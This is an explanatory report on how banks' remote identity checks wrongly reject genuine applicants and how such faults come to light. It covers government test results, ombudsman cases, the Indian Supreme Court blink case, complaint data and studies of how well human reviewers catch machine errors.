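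The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to US government agencies, wanted to know whether remote identity checks keep some people from public services. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Between August 2023 and April 2024, the GSA recruited people from across the country, and 3,991 completed the whole test. They used their own phones to photograph an identity card and take a selfie for each of five commercial products, in random order. The researchers reviewed every transaction by hand to remove likely fraud, so they could count any remaining rejection as an error, whichever step caused it.

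| Product (code name) | Genuine people rejected | Allowed deviation for any group | Groups outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 points | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 points | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants (rejected less often) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 points | Black participants and those with the darkest skin (rejected more often) |
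| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 points | None |

Nearly the same people used all five products, with the same phones and cards, so the gap of more than 40 percentage points between Marmot and Hedgehog must come mostly from the products. A bank can't use the results to avoid Hedgehog because the GSA left out the vendors' names. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) identifies six companies named in a privacy assessment for the study (TransUnion, Socure, Jumio, LexisNexis, Incode and red violet), but not which company made which product.

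A bank's rate of wrongful rejection could be lower than these figures. The participants never found out whether they had passed, so they had no reason to try again, whereas a real applicant might take a better photograph or visit a branch. A bank may also have wanted some of the rejections, since Fatima and colleagues list expired licences among the possible causes to examine later. The rate could also be higher, because the results leave out everyone who gave up partway through, and those people may have been less comfortable with the technology.

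The study also doesn't report how many frauds each product caught, so Marmot may be accurate or merely lenient. The GSA planned to find out which step caused the most false rejections, but the published results don't show how often a product misread a card and how often it failed to recognise a face.

These rates and Sumsub's claim that only 1 to 2% of cases end in a final rejection could both be true. Someone who fails, tries again and passes doesn't count as a final rejection, and neither does someone who fails twice and gives up.

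Fatima and colleagues concede that an error rate above 10% for the best product may seem high, but they argue that enrolling in person is less convenient and that asking only for a name, birth date and social security number makes fraud easier. That is a fair defence of remote checks in general, but it is little help to an applicant whose bank offers no alternative when the remote check fails.

### The same checks tested one at a time

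The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests the parts of an identity check separately, at a facility in Maryland. In its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, seven products judged whether identity documents were genuine. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise*, a webinar page from a participant, reports that the rally used more than 2,000 documents from 24 states, although the trade press mentions only Maryland and California. The fakes came from a DHS forensic laboratory.

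The products differed even more than in the GSA's study. The share of genuine documents they rejected ranged from 0.6% to more than 97%, and four of the seven missed the department's minimum standard on this measure, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The product that rejected more than 97% of genuine documents accepted more than 10% of fakes, so it was more likely to accept a fake than a genuine document.

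Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that two vendors did well in different ways. Incode's product rejected 0.6% of genuine documents and accepted 13.79% of fakes, while Microblink's rejected 3.15% of genuine documents and accepted 0.88% of fakes. In the earlier example of 10,000 applications, 100 of them fraudulent, Incode's rates would mean 59 wrongful rejections and about 14 accepted forgeries if every fraudster used a forged document. Microblink's would mean 312 and about one. A bank that chose Microblink's product over Incode's would turn away roughly 20 more honest people for each additional forger it stopped. Given the fines for admitting criminals, many banks would probably accept that trade-off.

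The rally also tested face matching in a trial of 16 systems. Three failed to match more than half of the genuine pairs of selfie and document, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Some failed before comparing any faces because they couldn't crop the portrait properly from the card. Among the best systems, Paravision's failed on fewer than 0.08% of genuine pairs, according to the company.

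Liveness checks did worse. DHS set a 5% limit on wrongly rejecting real people, and only two of the six active systems (those that ask the user to do something) met it. Identy.io's product stopped every attack but rejected 6% of real people.

Error rates like these are enough to produce a result like Marmot's. If errors are independent, a document check that wrongly rejects 3.15% of people, a face match at NIST's limit of 1%, and a liveness check that rejects 6% together reject 9.9%. That is close to Marmot's 10.5% in the GSA's study, but the agreement may be a coincidence because the products and conditions were different.

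DHS ran an earlier version of the document test with 12 products, 1,000 genuine cards and 1,000 fakes. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the results varied with the state that issued the card and the phone that took the picture. DHS has not published the detailed results, so the public doesn't know which states' residents fared worst. The department recommended choosing products with error rates below 10%, and NIST adopted that threshold in its guidelines, so a product that wrongly rejects 9% of genuine documents would meet it.

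All these document tests used American identity cards and driving licences, so they don't measure how often software misreads a foreign passport, a payslip or the date on a gas bill.

### Who fails more often

For each product, Fatima and colleagues tested whether any group's rejection rate was further from the average than chance would explain. They had recorded participants' age, gender, race and skin tone. To estimate the range that chance allows, they drew 1,000 new samples from these participants and noted how far the most extreme group's rate moved in each. They called a product inequitable if any group's actual rate fell outside that range.

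Dingo failed this test because its range was 10.3 to 21.3%, and it rejected more than 21.3% of Black participants and of participants with the darkest skin. Wombat differed in the other direction, rejecting fewer than 9.7% of Asian American and Pacific Islander participants.

A product can pass the test without treating all groups equally. Marmot could have rejected 6% of one group and 15% of another and still passed. The range is this wide partly because some groups were small, with only 576 participants in the darkest skin category. Three other products came close to their upper limits for that category, and a study with more participants might have found more differences. NIST's 25% limit on group differences in face matching would allow a deviation of only 2.6 percentage points from a rate of 10.5%, which is too small for the study to have detected reliably.

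Age made no significant difference in the GSA's study, but it did in the earlier DHS tests. Active liveness systems wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. Letting people try again would help both groups but could widen the relative gap. If each attempt is independent, 0.8% of the younger group and 4% of the older group would fail twice, so the older group's risk would rise from about twice the younger group's to about five times. A second attempt helps less if the same people tend to fail each time, for example because they find the instructions hard to follow.

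Researchers can compare error rates only across the groups they record. None of these studies reports error rates by document design, language or date format, the differences that matter most when software misreads a document.

### Why a bank can't count its own mistakes

The government's tests work because the organisers know from the start who is genuine. A bank doesn't know this in advance, and whether it finds out depends on whether it accepts or rejects the customer.

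If a bank accepts a fraudster, it usually finds out eventually, when a loan goes unpaid or a victim reports a stolen identity. If it accepts an honest applicant, the customer uses the account normally and the bank can reasonably conclude that it was right. If it rejects someone, it gets no later evidence of whether that person was honest, and its files contain the same failed check and refusal for honest applicants as for fraudsters. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which the system's own decision determines which cases ever get a label, meaning a recorded true answer.

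In the example with 10,000 applications, 297 of the 387 rejections were wrongful, but the bank knows only that it rejected 387 people and that ten of the 9,613 it accepted turned out to be fraudsters. Those facts are consistent with any number of wrongful rejections from zero to 387. The false positive rate could therefore be anything from zero to 3.9%, and the false discovery rate anything from zero to 100%.

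The bank can measure the fraud rate among the customers it accepts, but that rate may be misleading. About 0.10% of accepted customers turned out to be fraudsters. Suppose the bank tightens its rules, stopping five more fraudsters but also turning away another 2,000 honest people. The fraud rate falls to 0.07%, and the change looks like a success on the bank's dashboard.

Retraining can make such mistakes permanent. Suppose that 40 of the 297 wrongful rejections each month involve bills from one supplier, whose day-first dates the software misreads. If the bank trains a new model on a year of its past decisions and labels every rejection as fraud, the training data will contain 480 genuine bills marked as fraudulent. The model may learn to associate that supplier's logo or layout with fraud, and the association will remain even if an engineer later corrects how the software reads dates. If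 the bank also tests the new model against its old decisions, the test will count wrongful rejections of that supplier's customers as correct.

The bank could instead leave the rejected cases out of the training data. That removes the false labels, but it also leaves few examples of the kind of bill the old system rejected. The new model may then classify such bills as suspicious because they differ from those it was trained on.

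Labels are scarce throughout research on financial crime, as examples from the review by Jensen and Iosifidis show. A study of false invoices in Chile covered 582,161 firms, but investigators had established whether the firm was fraudulent for only 1,692 of them. Another study looked at 335 suppliers of a company on trial for money laundering. Investigators had identified 23 of them as colluders, and the researchers treated the other 312 as innocent, though they expected that some were not. A bank that marks every rejected applicant as a fraudster instead assumes that the people it hasn't investigated are guilty, usually without allowing for the possibility that some are innocent.

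### How lenders deal with the same gap

Lenders have the same problem, because they see repayment only on the loans they grant. A credit-scoring model built from those loans describes applicants the previous model approved. *Reject inference* methods estimate how the refused applicants would have behaved.

One method gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones. Say a lender had 400 applicants with borderline scores, accepted 100 of them, and saw 10 default. Using this method, the lender would assume that 10% of the other 300 would have defaulted too. That is reasonable if the lender chose the 100 roughly at random. If a loan officer picked them because they made a good impression, the estimate is probably too low, and the lender couldn't tell from its own data.

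A second method uses credit bureau data. Some refused applicants borrow from another lender, and the bureau records whether they repay. The first lender can then see how at least some of its refusals would have turned out.

Neither method transfers easily to onboarding. Banks generally have no shared file showing whether a person refused by one bank has since been an unremarkable customer of another. Weighting needs accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones. In the earlier example of the misread utility bills, the checker rejected every household billed on the 3rd of the month, so the bank has no accepted households with that billing date for comparison. An analyst could use households billed on the 20th instead, on the grounds that billing dates are unrelated to honesty, but would think to do this only if they already suspected that the date affected the rejections.

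A bank checking documents can identify its wrongful rejections more easily than a lender can. A lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but a trained person can often still determine whether a rejected document was genuine by looking at the stored image or asking the issuer. Fatima and colleagues mention one such source, the records of state motor vehicle departments, as a way to make identity checks more accurate. A bank could therefore estimate its wrongful rejections by investigating some of the people it refused, instead of depending on them to report its mistakes.

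### How rarely a complaint arrives

Suppose that 2% of the 40 people the date error shuts out each month complain to the bank. The 2% is an assumption, as there is no published figure for how many wrongly rejected applicants complain. The bank would then receive an average of 0.8 complaints a month, or fewer than ten a year, and none in 45% of months. These results would be quite different at other complaint rates.

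| Share who complain | Complaints a month | Time to the third complaint, on average | People rejected by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2 | 15 months | 600 |
| 2% | 0.8 | just under 4 months | 150 |
| 10% | 4 | about 3 weeks | 30 |

Three complaints are about the fewest that might make anyone suspect a pattern. At a 2% complaint rate, the month's other 257 wrongful rejections produce about five more, and they all arrive among everything else that customers write to a bank about.

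Few people probably complain, because an applicant who can open an account at another bank the same afternoon gains little from arguing with the first. In the PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 55% of financial firms said they had lost business because users abandoned onboarding, but a firm can't easily tell whether a user got bored or gave up after the software rejected a valid document three times.

Those who do complain often can't say what went wrong. If the message was no more specific than "We could not verify your profile", they can't know that the software read 3 November as 11 March, and some will blame their own photograph. They will tell the bank that it refused a valid bill, but a forger would say the same, so the complaint alone doesn't show that the rejection was wrong.

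The employee who answers the complaint may also be unable to explain the rejection. Jensen and Iosifidis note that banks are not allowed to disclose information about money-laundering alarms, since a warning would help a real criminal. A misread utility bill is not such an alarm, but an employee who sees only that the system declined the applicant on suspicion of fraud may not know the difference, and saying nothing is safer for the employee. The applicant then never supplies the detail that would have exposed the error, for example that the bill was two weeks old.

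Firms also sort complaints into categories, and a complaint about the date error could go under account opening, problems with the app, identity documents or poor service. If half of these complaints end up in the wrong category, then on the 2% assumption the bank receives the third correctly filed one after seven and a half months, when it has turned away 300 people.

### What the American complaint data can show

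A regulator that collects complaints about many firms might notice an error that no single firm would. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which forwards complaints to financial companies for a response, has the largest public collection, but a problem as small as a misread document is now hard to find in it.

The CFPB received about 6,635,400 complaints in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), up from nearly 3.2 million in 2024 and 1.6 million in 2023, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB received 6.6M consumer complaints in 2025* (2026). About 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints, or 88%, concerned credit reporting, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). The remaining complaints, roughly 800,000, covered everything else, including debt collection, credit cards, bank accounts and money transfers. Only a small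 part of these concerned refusals of new accounts, and a misread document caused only a small part of those refusals.

Some reports blame artificial intelligence for the increase. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, writes that complaints had risen fivefold by September 2026 because ordinary people could now write them with a chatbot's help. Chen credits the finding to Chris Schmitz, an AI governance researcher, but gives no starting year. The bureau's annual counts show a fourfold rise between 2023 and 2025, so a fivefold rise by September 2026 is plausible, but there is no published total for 2026 to check it against. The annual counts also don't show how many complaints a chatbot wrote.

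The bureau's own, less favourable explanation is that credit repair firms, which charge people to get bad entries removed from their credit files, flood the system with mass-produced AI disputes, as Berry reports in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*. Both explanations could be partly right, and the totals don't show how much each contributes.

Some independent evidence of abuse predates the latest increase. Santhana (2024), in *CFPB’s Complaint System Is Being Manipulated; Are AI Tools the Answer?*, describes how analysts at his consultancy, Davies, searched complaints about credit bureaus for identical wording from different postcodes. They found more than 100 and estimated that at least 2% of complaints about credit bureaus might be fraudulent. The search caught only exact copies, so it would have missed complaints reworded by a chatbot.

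Santhana's example of a copied complaint is from someone who applied for a credit card and "was denied without explanation". He finds the repetition highly suspicious because genuine complaints tend to contain specific details. But a wrongly rejected applicant who received no explanation has few details to give, and a systematic error leaves many people with the same story. If some of them ask the same chatbot for help, their complaints will be even more alike. A filter that removes near-duplicates to fight abuse could therefore remove strong evidence that a system is repeating a mistake.

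The bureau has responded to the volume of complaints by making them harder to file. In June 2026 it announced a revision of its complaint system, aimed particularly at credit reporting. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) calls it one of the most significant since the bureau began taking complaints in 2011. The bureau has also proposed cutting the team that handles complaints by 40% from its size at the start of 2025, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). Diane Thompson of the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, accuses the bureau of deliberately creating barriers to reports of illegal and abusive conduct, in the center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*.

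According to Berry, people who complain must now use two-factor authentication and have their identity and address verified. These checks may well deter firms that file complaints in bulk. They could also stop someone from complaining that a bank's software failed to verify her identity and address.

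## How have such failures come to light?

No public, named case appears to fit the whole pattern, in which a bank's software misreads a genuine document and refuses everyone who holds one like it, and the bank learns of the fault from their complaints. Several cases fit part of it. Metro Bank's application system declined a man after he entered a foreign country of birth on a form. TSB mistook a genuine driving licence for a forgery, though perhaps without using software. An Indian bank would not open an account for a woman who could not blink at its camera. In all three cases, the person who was refused had to raise the problem, and nobody has established how many others the same fault affected.

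Most of the British cases come from the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between financial firms and individual customers. Its published decisions name the firm but not the customer, and are identified by reference number. An ombudsman writes each decision to settle a single dispute, so it contains little about how the software worked.

### One changed answer at Metro Bank

The closest match is the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4009114* (2023). Mr N applied to Metro Bank for an account and gave his true country of birth, and the bank refused him. He applied again with the same details, except that he claimed to have been born in the UK, and the bank accepted him. The decision changed when he changed that one field, so he had tested the bank's process without access to its systems.

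When Mr N complained, Metro explained that it sometimes needed extra documents from people born abroad, but that its online system didn't recognise every such case. The system recorded his country of birth correctly, then declined him instead of asking for the documents. This was a wrongful rejection, and the error was systematic, because anyone in the same position would presumably have been declined too. But the software didn't misread a document, and nothing in the case suggests that a trained model made the decision. An ordinary rule that didn't cover his situation could have produced the same result.

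Mr N suspected discrimination, and the evidence for a software flaw is mostly Metro's own account. That account is believable, though, because Metro told him which documents it needed, and it would have had little reason to do that if it simply didn't want customers born overseas.

The number of other people affected is unknown, and so is the number of countries the system misses. When Mr N raised wider questions, the ombudsman replied that he could consider only Mr N's own complaint. Metro said it had reported the flaw to its developers. Mr N asked for proof, but the ombudsman would not order the bank to hand over private conversations. Metro had already paid Mr N £50, and the ombudsman awarded him another £100. There is no public confirmation that Metro fixed the system or contacted anyone else it had refused.

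### A British passport in the wrong category

Mr O, the customer in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3657092* (2023), had two nationalities, one of them British. He selected the other one when he applied to NatWest online, so the system required a residence permit or a visa. He had neither, because British citizens don't need them, so he tried his British passport and driving licence. The system rejected both because they weren't the required type of document. After three attempts, it declined the application and sent an automatic email that gave no reason.

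Like Mr N, he found the cause by trying again elsewhere. He applied to another bank in the same group, which used the same application process, but this time he selected British as his nationality, and the account opened without trouble.

This case is closer to the document problem than the Metro case is. The system correctly distinguished a British passport from a residence permit, but wrongly treated the passport as no evidence that Mr O could live in Britain. Any dual national who answered the question as he did would have the same problem. But the software worked as its designers intended, and they had left out an option.

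The ombudsman found it reasonable for the system to reject documents that didn't match the category, and noted that, because the process was fully automated, "no one was able to step in". She awarded Mr O £250, made up of £150 for a joining offer he had missed and £100 for distress and inconvenience. NatWest had written to him twice before it acknowledged, in its submission to the ombudsman service, that it should have told him to select British, though its second letter did offer him the option of a phone call to its "Exceptions" team.

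Other customers have failed checks over smaller mismatches. In the ombudsman service's *DRN-4802760* (2024), Ms C had entered "Mrs" on NatWest's form, but her identity document gave her title as "Ms". The automated system required the two to match whenever the document showed a title. Ms C then used her passport, which shows no title, and had her account the same day, but anyone else whose document showed a different title from the form would meet the same obstacle. The ombudsman accepted that the law on customer checks doesn't require a title, but still found NatWest's request for more evidence reasonable.

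In the ombudsman service's *DRN-5320866*, NatWest refused a business's documents partly because an address did not exactly match the one on the application. The applicant said that preparing the documents had cost about £250. In *DRN-5628129* (2025), Santander refused a man's council tax bill and bank statement because they did not show his full name as it appeared on his driving licence. The ombudsman gave the example of "Mr J Doe" on one document and "Mr John Doe" on another. An investigator at the service thought Santander should have accepted the documents, but the ombudsman disagreed and faulted the bank only for failing to explain what it wanted. Neither case shows that software made the comparison.

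If a bank counts an error only when its system departs from its own rules, it will count the flaw at Metro but not the case of Mr O's passport, even though both men were eligible for the accounts they wanted.

### A genuine licence recorded as a fake

Refusal had worse consequences for Mr A, whose dispute with TSB is the subject of the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-1856183* (2020). He applied for an account on 3 August 2019. TSB opened it, then closed it after reviewing his documents. According to Mr A, the bank told him only that he had supplied a provisional driving licence, which it couldn't accept.

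Later that year he found out that TSB had also recorded a marker against him with CIFAS, a British fraud alert service, for using a falsified document. He said he couldn't apply for an account elsewhere, and his insurer cancelled his car insurance because of the marker, so he could no longer drive. TSB refused to remove the marker. He then complained to CIFAS, which replied that TSB had provided evidence of the falsification.

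The DVLA, the agency that issues British driving licences, confirmed in a letter that the licence was genuine. Mr A had given TSB enough evidence by December 2019, but the bank took around six more months to remove the marker. The ombudsman ordered TSB to pay £500 and write a letter of apology that Mr A could show to insurers.

This rejection of a genuine document is well documented, but the record doesn't show whether a program or an employee judged the licence to be false, what looked wrong with it, or whether TSB rejected other provisional licences. Another bank had also recorded a marker against Mr A. If both banks used the same supplier's check, one fault could have caused both markers, but the other bank may equally have had its own reason.

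A genuine document doesn't always mean that the refusal was wrong. HSBC declined Mr S's application and filed a fraud marker because it believed his driving licence was fraudulent. In the ombudsman service's *DRN-6308078* (2026), the investigator checked with the DVLA, concluded that the licence was genuine and told HSBC to remove the marker. HSBC agreed at first, but then produced evidence that Mr S had applied under three identities, including driving licences in two other names and accompanying selfies. Mr S blamed an identical twin. The ombudsman thought the photographs probably showed one person and found the marker fair because Mr S had told HSBC that he had never used another name.

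That case is a good reason to be careful with one-sided accounts. *Fraud marker placed by Barclays over legitimate utility bill*, a post on the MoneySavingExpert consumer forum, describes a marker that Barclays filed over a partner's bill from Octopus Energy. According to the post, the supplier produced the bill by hand because it had added the partner to the account between billing dates, and it later confirmed that the bill was genuine. A hand-made bill might well have an unfamiliar layout that forgery detectors flag. But nobody has published Barclays' side or verified the documents, and the writer doesn't know whether software was involved, so the post is only anecdotal evidence.

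### A customer who could not blink

Pragya Prasun survived an acid attack that left her unable to blink. In July 2023 she went to an ICICI Bank branch in India to open an account. NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC* reports that staff insisted she blink for the "live photograph", a liveness test, although she was there in person. She faced the same demand when she tried to buy a SIM card, and eventually bought one in her spouse's name.

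Prasun described her experience on social media, where it caused an outcry, and a bank executive then offered to make an exception for her. She decided this wouldn't help others with the same difficulty, and went to court. The judges heard her case together with that of Amar Jain, who is blind and had similar trouble with digital identity checks.

In the Supreme Court of India case *Pragya Prasun and Others v. Union of India and Others* (2025), the Reserve Bank of India, which regulates the banks, submitted that its rules didn't require anyone to blink, and that an official on a video call could establish that a customer was real by asking varied questions. The telecommunications department and the securities and pensions regulators also denied that blinking was the only permitted method. Firms or their software suppliers seem to have turned a general requirement for a live photograph into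 a requirement to blink, which branch staff seem to have mistaken for the law.

The telecommunications department had meanwhile made things harder by abolishing paper-based checks from 1 January 2024. On 12 February, Prasun complained to the department, which had the power to change the rules. Her complaint led it to let disabled customers use paper again for SIM cards on 19 March, five weeks later. The banking case took until 30 April 2025, 21 months after she visited the branch.

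The court issued 20 directions. One requires a human officer with the power to override automated rejections when a disability prevents someone from completing the check. Others require periodic accessibility audits and the participation of blind people in testing new apps and features. These measures could expose a fault before it excludes a customer.

The Reserve Bank of India (2025) has since amended its KYC directions. A firm may not reject an application "without application of mind", and the officer concerned must record the reasons. In August 2025 the bank also told lenders, payment companies and others to comply with the court's directions, according to Taxscan's *RBI Directs KYC Reforms in Finance Sector for Persons with Disabilities*.

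The failure involved a face rather than a document, and employees were present when it happened. No one counted how many people it had kept out. But the outcome was very different from Mr N's £150, because the court could order changes for everyone in the same position.

### When the first explanation is wrong

A complaint gives a firm a chance to find a fault, but the firm may look for it in the wrong place. In July 2025 Revolut asked an existing customer, Miss F, for information for an account review, and she supplied it. On 17 September her partner sent about $28,500 towards a house purchase, but Revolut returned the money because the review was unfinished and her account was restricted.

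According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6089611* (2026), Revolut first answered a customer's complaint by saying she had not provided the information by the deadline. She disputed this, and Revolut looked again and found a "system bug" in the verification process. By then the money had arrived, 12 days late. The ombudsman raised her compensation from £75 to £200.

Revolut found a fault in its own software because Miss F kept pursuing the matter. If she had accepted the first answer, the firm's records would have shown a late customer as the cause of the delay. The case isn't about onboarding, and there is no figure for how many other accounts the bug affected.

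Nobody re-examined the software in Ms H's case. She has dyspraxia, which affects her coordination, and could not take a photograph of her passport that the automated system at Zopa, a digital bank, would accept. She tried a larger phone, and a relative without a disability took one of the two photographs she submitted, but the system rejected both. Zopa has no branches where she could show the passport, and it did not accept identity documents by email or post. The ombudsman service's *DRN-6043002* (2026) found that ten days was long enough for her to get help and that the relative "was simply unsuccessful".

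That may be right, since passports are shiny and awkward to photograph. But two people would also have failed repeatedly if the software had trouble with that particular passport. The published reasoning covers Ms H's disability, the size of the phone and the time she had, but not whether the software might have rejected a readable image. Someone could have tested that by looking at the two photographs.

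Some complaints from rejected applicants may never appear in complaint figures. In the ombudsman service's decision *DRN-5620190*, an employee at a Barclays branch refused to open an account for Mr M because of the documents he brought. He phoned the bank several times that day to complain. Barclays told him that it could only log feedback because he wasn't a customer, although he could still take the matter further. A few days later he applied online with a document the branch had refused, and the application succeeded.

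In this case an employee refused the document and the online process accepted it. The employee may have been wrong, or the online check may have been too lenient. People refused at onboarding often aren't customers of the firm. If a bank files their objections as feedback, a compliance team that reads only complaints will miss much of the evidence about wrongful rejections.

### Journalists and closed accounts

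Reporters can collect and connect cases that would otherwise remain separate complaints. *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?*, by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes the group's investigation with the news agency Agence France-Presse into why banks had closed or blocked the accounts of apparently legitimate customers.

One of them was Atilio Andrade, who ran a small money-transfer business in Valencia. His first bank blocked his accounts without explanation, and his second froze them almost immediately. After months of asking, he learned that the second bank had labelled his money transfers as currency exchange. An expert told the reporters that banks treat currency exchange as high-risk, so the wrong label might have triggered automated alerts. He spent two years fighting the decisions.

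Koffi Agodjro, an imam in France, was working as a chaplain at the 2024 Olympics when he found that a bank had closed his mosque's account without giving a reason. He learned from the interior ministry that the same thing had happened to other groups.

The reporters could not establish that an algorithm had caused either man's problem. Andrade's first bank denied using artificial intelligence to close accounts. After the reporters obtained compliance documents describing automated detection of suspicious operations, the bank changed its explanation and said that it used algorithms but a person always had the final say. That may be true, but if so, it would be very hard to tell from outside whether the person had corrected the algorithm or just agreed with it.

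AlgorithmWatch concludes that such errors are very common, but gives no count. The cases it investigated involved existing customers who were under suspicion because of their transactions or their organisation, not an identity document. The investigation is good evidence that people outside a bank can spend months on a case without learning what the software did.

### The cases side by side

| Firm | What went wrong | How it came out | Time taken | Result |
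|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro Bank | System declined an applicant instead of asking for documents | Applicant changed one answer and applied again | Not published | £150; Metro said it told its developers |
| NatWest (Mr O) | No way to use a British passport after choosing another nationality | Applicant tried a sister bank | Not published | £250; refusal itself found reasonable |
| TSB | Bank recorded a genuine licence as falsified | Licensing agency confirmed it was genuine | About ten months from application to removal of the marker | £500 and an apology |
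| ICICI Bank | Live photograph required a blink | Applicant went public, then to court | 21 months to the judgment | New national directions |
| Revolut | Bug delayed an existing customer's verification | Bank reviewed her complaint a second time | Over 12 weeks from the first request for information | £200 |
| Andrade's second bank | Money transfers labelled as currency exchange | Customer made repeated inquiries | Months to learn of the label; two years of dispute | Not published |

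### Do such failures surface only through complaints?

Some failures have come to light through testing rather than complaints. US government tests exposed very inaccurate products, and researchers at OCBC and John Hancock also found errors in their tests. But none of these tests shows how a bank discovered that a system already in use was turning customers away.

In the live cases here, someone outside the firm objected first. This is not strong evidence that outsiders usually find such failures, because an ombudsman can only decide complaints. All ten of the British decisions therefore began with a complaint, and would have done so even if banks found nearly every fault themselves.

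The ombudsman's process also removes some of the clearest cases. An investigator first proposes an outcome, and these cases went to an ombudsman because the customer or the bank disagreed with it. If a bank admits that its software misread a bill, pays compensation and satisfies the customer, no dispute is left. Published decisions are therefore likely to contain more arguable refusals, such as Ms C's, and fewer plain malfunctions than banks' own complaint files.

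Faults that a firm finds internally are even less likely to become public. Suppose an analyst at a bank notices that refusals of one energy supplier's bills have tripled, and an engineer fixes the date-format error responsible that afternoon. The bank has little to gain from announcing the fault, and doing so would embarrass it, invite claims from the people it had refused and perhaps help forgers understand its checks.

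The effect on the public record could be large. In an invented example, banks have 100 such faults in a year, find 80 of them internally and learn of the other 20 from complaints. If one of the 80 and five of the 20 become public, complaints will account for five of the six public cases but only one in five of all the faults. Nobody can work out the real proportions from the public cases without knowing how often each kind of discovery is published.

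The cases do support a narrower claim, that firms' own checks sometimes miss a fault until a customer points it out. Revolut is the best example, because it found the bug only after rejecting Miss F's first account. Metro is a less certain example, because the bank may have known about the flaw before Mr N wrote and not fixed it.

What the customers could prove also mattered. Mr N had two applications that differed in one answer, Mr O had an account at a sister bank, and Mr A had a letter from the agency that issued his licence. Ms H had only her word that she and a relative had tried their best. Rejected applicants will rarely have evidence as good as the men's, and they shouldn't have to give a false country of birth to get it. A bank can run Mr N's comparison itself by submitting two invented applications, identical except for country of birth, to its test system and checking whether it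 declines only one.

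## How well do human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

At many firms, an employee reviews some of the applications that software rejects, either before the rejection takes effect or after the applicant objects. No published experiment appears to measure how often these reviewers overturn a wrongful rejection. But researchers have tested people on similar work, such as checking figures that software took from a table, reading mammograms with a computer's advice, and comparing faces with passport photos. When the machine was wrong, people got the right answer from about a fifth to about four fifths of the time.

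### What the reviewer has to work with

The software recorded the date on the electricity bill, 03/11/2026, as 11 March instead of 3 November. If the reviewer's screen shows only "Proof of address: issued 11 March 2026, fail", a reviewer who applies the rule correctly in December will confirm the rejection, because a bill from March is too old by then.

If she can open the image of the bill, she has a chance of seeing the mistake, but that may not be enough. If she compares the digits in the date, they will all match. She has to know that this supplier writes the day first, or have time to look for a clue, such as a billing period that ends on 31/10/2026. She also needs to know which check failed, because if the screen shows "suspected fraud", she may spend her few minutes examining the logo.

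Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to approve the applicant. The staff at the ICICI branch could see that Pragya Prasun was alive, but they still insisted that she blink.

### Checking figures that a machine has read

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to this kind of work. The researchers showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to say whether it was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, basing the wrong ones on errors that language models had made on such tables. The results cover seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

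Participants caught 82% of errors such as a misread digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, such as one for a different year. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules about which emissions counted, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

The date error is more like the last group, because the characters match and the reviewer has to know how to interpret them. In the earlier example, it shut out 40 people a month. If reviewers caught 31% of these cases, they would reverse about 12 rejections and confirm about 28. At 77%, they would reverse about 31. These rates come from a different task, so they only illustrate how much the number of reversals could depend on the kind of error.

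Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This small amount of extra work led them to make fewer corrections, but overall accuracy hardly changed because they also changed fewer figures that were already right. Many review screens probably also make it more work to overturn a rejection than to confirm it, by requiring a written justification instead of one click. The Reserve Bank of India's rule adds work to rejections instead, by requiring an officer to record the reasons for them.

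Most participants were not specialists, and they earned £1.95 for the task. But professionals can do badly too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from an AI. In 12 of 40 cases, the suggestion was deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

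This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The experienced radiologists were less prone to it but still went wrong on more than half of the misleading cases. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted.

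### Professionals who overrule the machine

Reviewers can also ignore a machine's advice too often. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes how each professional saw 12 pairs of people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The candidates were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game of trust for money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen candidate had performed.

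About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

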